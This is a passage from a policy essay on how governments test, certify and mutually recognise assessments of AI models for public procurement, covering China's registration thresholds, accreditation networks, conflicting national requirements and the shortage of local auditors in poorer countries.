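Accrediting these testers would be difficult at this stage. To accredit a laboratory, an accreditor normally checks that its methods are valid and its results repeatable. That is straightforward for a laboratory that measures lead in paint, but much harder for one that tests chatbots. Singapore's approach builds up experience before anyone settles the rules, but for now buyers have to judge the testers themselves.

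### China's registration and state evaluators

In China, a developer generally must register a generative AI model with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The developer first assesses the model, alone or with an outside firm, and officials can run their own tests.

Guidance from 2024 sets numerical pass marks. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The risks tested include discrimination and privacy, as well as political content that the state forbids.

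Registration is government permission rather than an independent certificate, but in purchasing it works much like a pass/fail condition. A Chinese housing agency would normally need a registered model for a chatbot that tenants use.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is part of the industry ministry, also tests AI models and issues graded certificates. Chinese buyers often give points in tenders for certificates such as CMMI, and they could easily do the same for the academy's grades. There is little good evidence on how many do, so the academy's influence on AI contracts is uncertain.

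State evaluators have much clearer power over computers. In December 2023, China's finance and industry ministries told government bodies to require approved processors and operating systems when buying PCs. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published the evaluation results, and its first list had 18 processors, none from Intel or AMD. The evaluators reportedly gave the most weight to how much of the design and production took place in China. In late 2025, officials reportedly added Chinese AI chips to a list of approved products for government buyers. A state could exclude foreign AI models in the same way and describe the process as a security assessment.

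### How one country accepts another's certificates

A company that sells to ten governments would rather not pay for ten assessments. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and report that companies don't know which to follow or which firms to hire for assessments.

Accreditation networks deal with part of this problem. Suppose a Korean company shows a British buyer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a Korean certifier the buyer has never heard of. Accreditors from other countries inspect the certifier's Korean accreditor. If the accreditor passes, it can sign an agreement under which members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. UKAS, the British accreditor, goes through the same process, so the buyer can trust the certificate about as much as a British one. Since January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation has combined the two networks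 that used to run these agreements for certifiers and laboratories.

But membership of a network doesn't oblige a government to accept certificates. British notified bodies lost their powers under EU law at the start of 2021, when the UK left the single market, though their laboratories and staff were as competent as before. BSI kept its EU customers by using a Dutch subsidiary.

Governments need an agreement of their own to give recognition legal force. The AI Act allows foreign certifiers to act as notified bodies if their country has such an agreement with the EU. Singapore has similar arrangements with Finland, Germany and South Korea for its smart home device security label. Recognition is fairly easy for these devices because the countries base their labels on much the same technical requirements, such as not shipping a camera with a default password.

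#### Why this is harder for AI models

Governments are concerned about different risks from AI models. CSIS finds that US bills on frontier AI focus on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. An accurate report written for a US law may therefore leave out much of what a European buyer needs.

The requirements sometimes conflict. A model that refuses to answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square may pass the Chinese test, but a US agency that uses GSA's contract clause wants factual questions answered accurately. It would make no sense for the two governments to recognise each other's results on this point.

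Security is another obstacle, because the most thorough assessments need access to a model's internals, which a government may not want foreigners to have. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, the US government blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. While that order applied, a European assessor could not have tested either model, even through an ordinary chat window.

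Under the Common Criteria, more than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates for IT products. Since 2014 they have mostly limited this to the lower levels of assurance, and a country can refuse recognition on grounds of national security. Countries may limit recognition of AI certificates in the same way. Foreign buyers would then get only the least thorough certificates, without the findings of the deepest audits.

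Governments may also want control for its own sake. France's SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive cloud services limits any single owner from outside the EU to 24 percent of a provider, and all such owners together to 39 percent. A provider that exceeds these limits can't qualify by holding a foreign certificate. South Korea's security rules for public-sector cloud services kept the large American providers out for years, until officials created an easier tier for less sensitive data. Such rules address the risk that a foreign court might order a provider to hand over data.

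Partial recognition looks more realistic. Two countries could accept each other's findings on whether a developer protects its model weights, keeps honest test records and supplies the version it tested, because these don't depend on where the buyer is. Each country would then run its own tests of how the model treats local people and handles local law.

### Countries that import their certifiers

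Many countries have nobody to run those local tests. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. Nearly all the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and those that accredit them, are in richer countries, so when Odisha requires that certificate, it gives much of the authority over its bidders to institutions abroad.

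Tests developed in one country can miss failures in another. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report on three academic audits in India of commercial services for recognising faces or speech. In all three, services that did well on Western test data did much worse on Indian faces and voices. A certificate based on the Western data would have been accurate for that data but would have overstated how well the services worked for the people an Indian buyer served.

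A test result may not transfer to a new place even if the system is equally accurate there. Suppose a tool for identifying children at risk catches 90 percent of children who are at risk and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who aren't. In a city where 10 percent of 100,000 children are at risk, it flags 9,000 correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so half its warnings are right. In a second city with as many children but only 1 percent at risk, it flags 900 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so about one warning in twelve is right. The same certificate would describe the tool in both cities, but most of the families social workers investigated because of its warnings in the second would have been wrongly flagged.

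Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe a real system of this kind, which scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country using 280 variables. Their organisation, Eticas, found that it mostly detected poverty and often scored children who had not been in its training data. The report was finished in 2020 but never released, so other governments considering a similar tool could not learn from it.

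They argue that the underlying problem is money rather than skill, because assessors appear where someone pays for assessments. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028 but gives less than 0.5% (under $21 million) to oversight. They want development banks and charities, which finance many of these systems, to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Eticas sells such evaluations and would benefit, but the argument is still persuasive because these funders already attach conditions to the projects they pay for.

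The condition would need careful wording. If a bank required only "an independent audit", borrowers might hire the best-known foreign firm and get tests designed for somewhere else. The bank could ask for tests on local data and in local languages, with at least one local assessor on the team, and insist on publication. On a $5 million project, setting aside 1 percent ($50,000) might pay for one modest assessment and give a local team some of the experience needed to lead the next.
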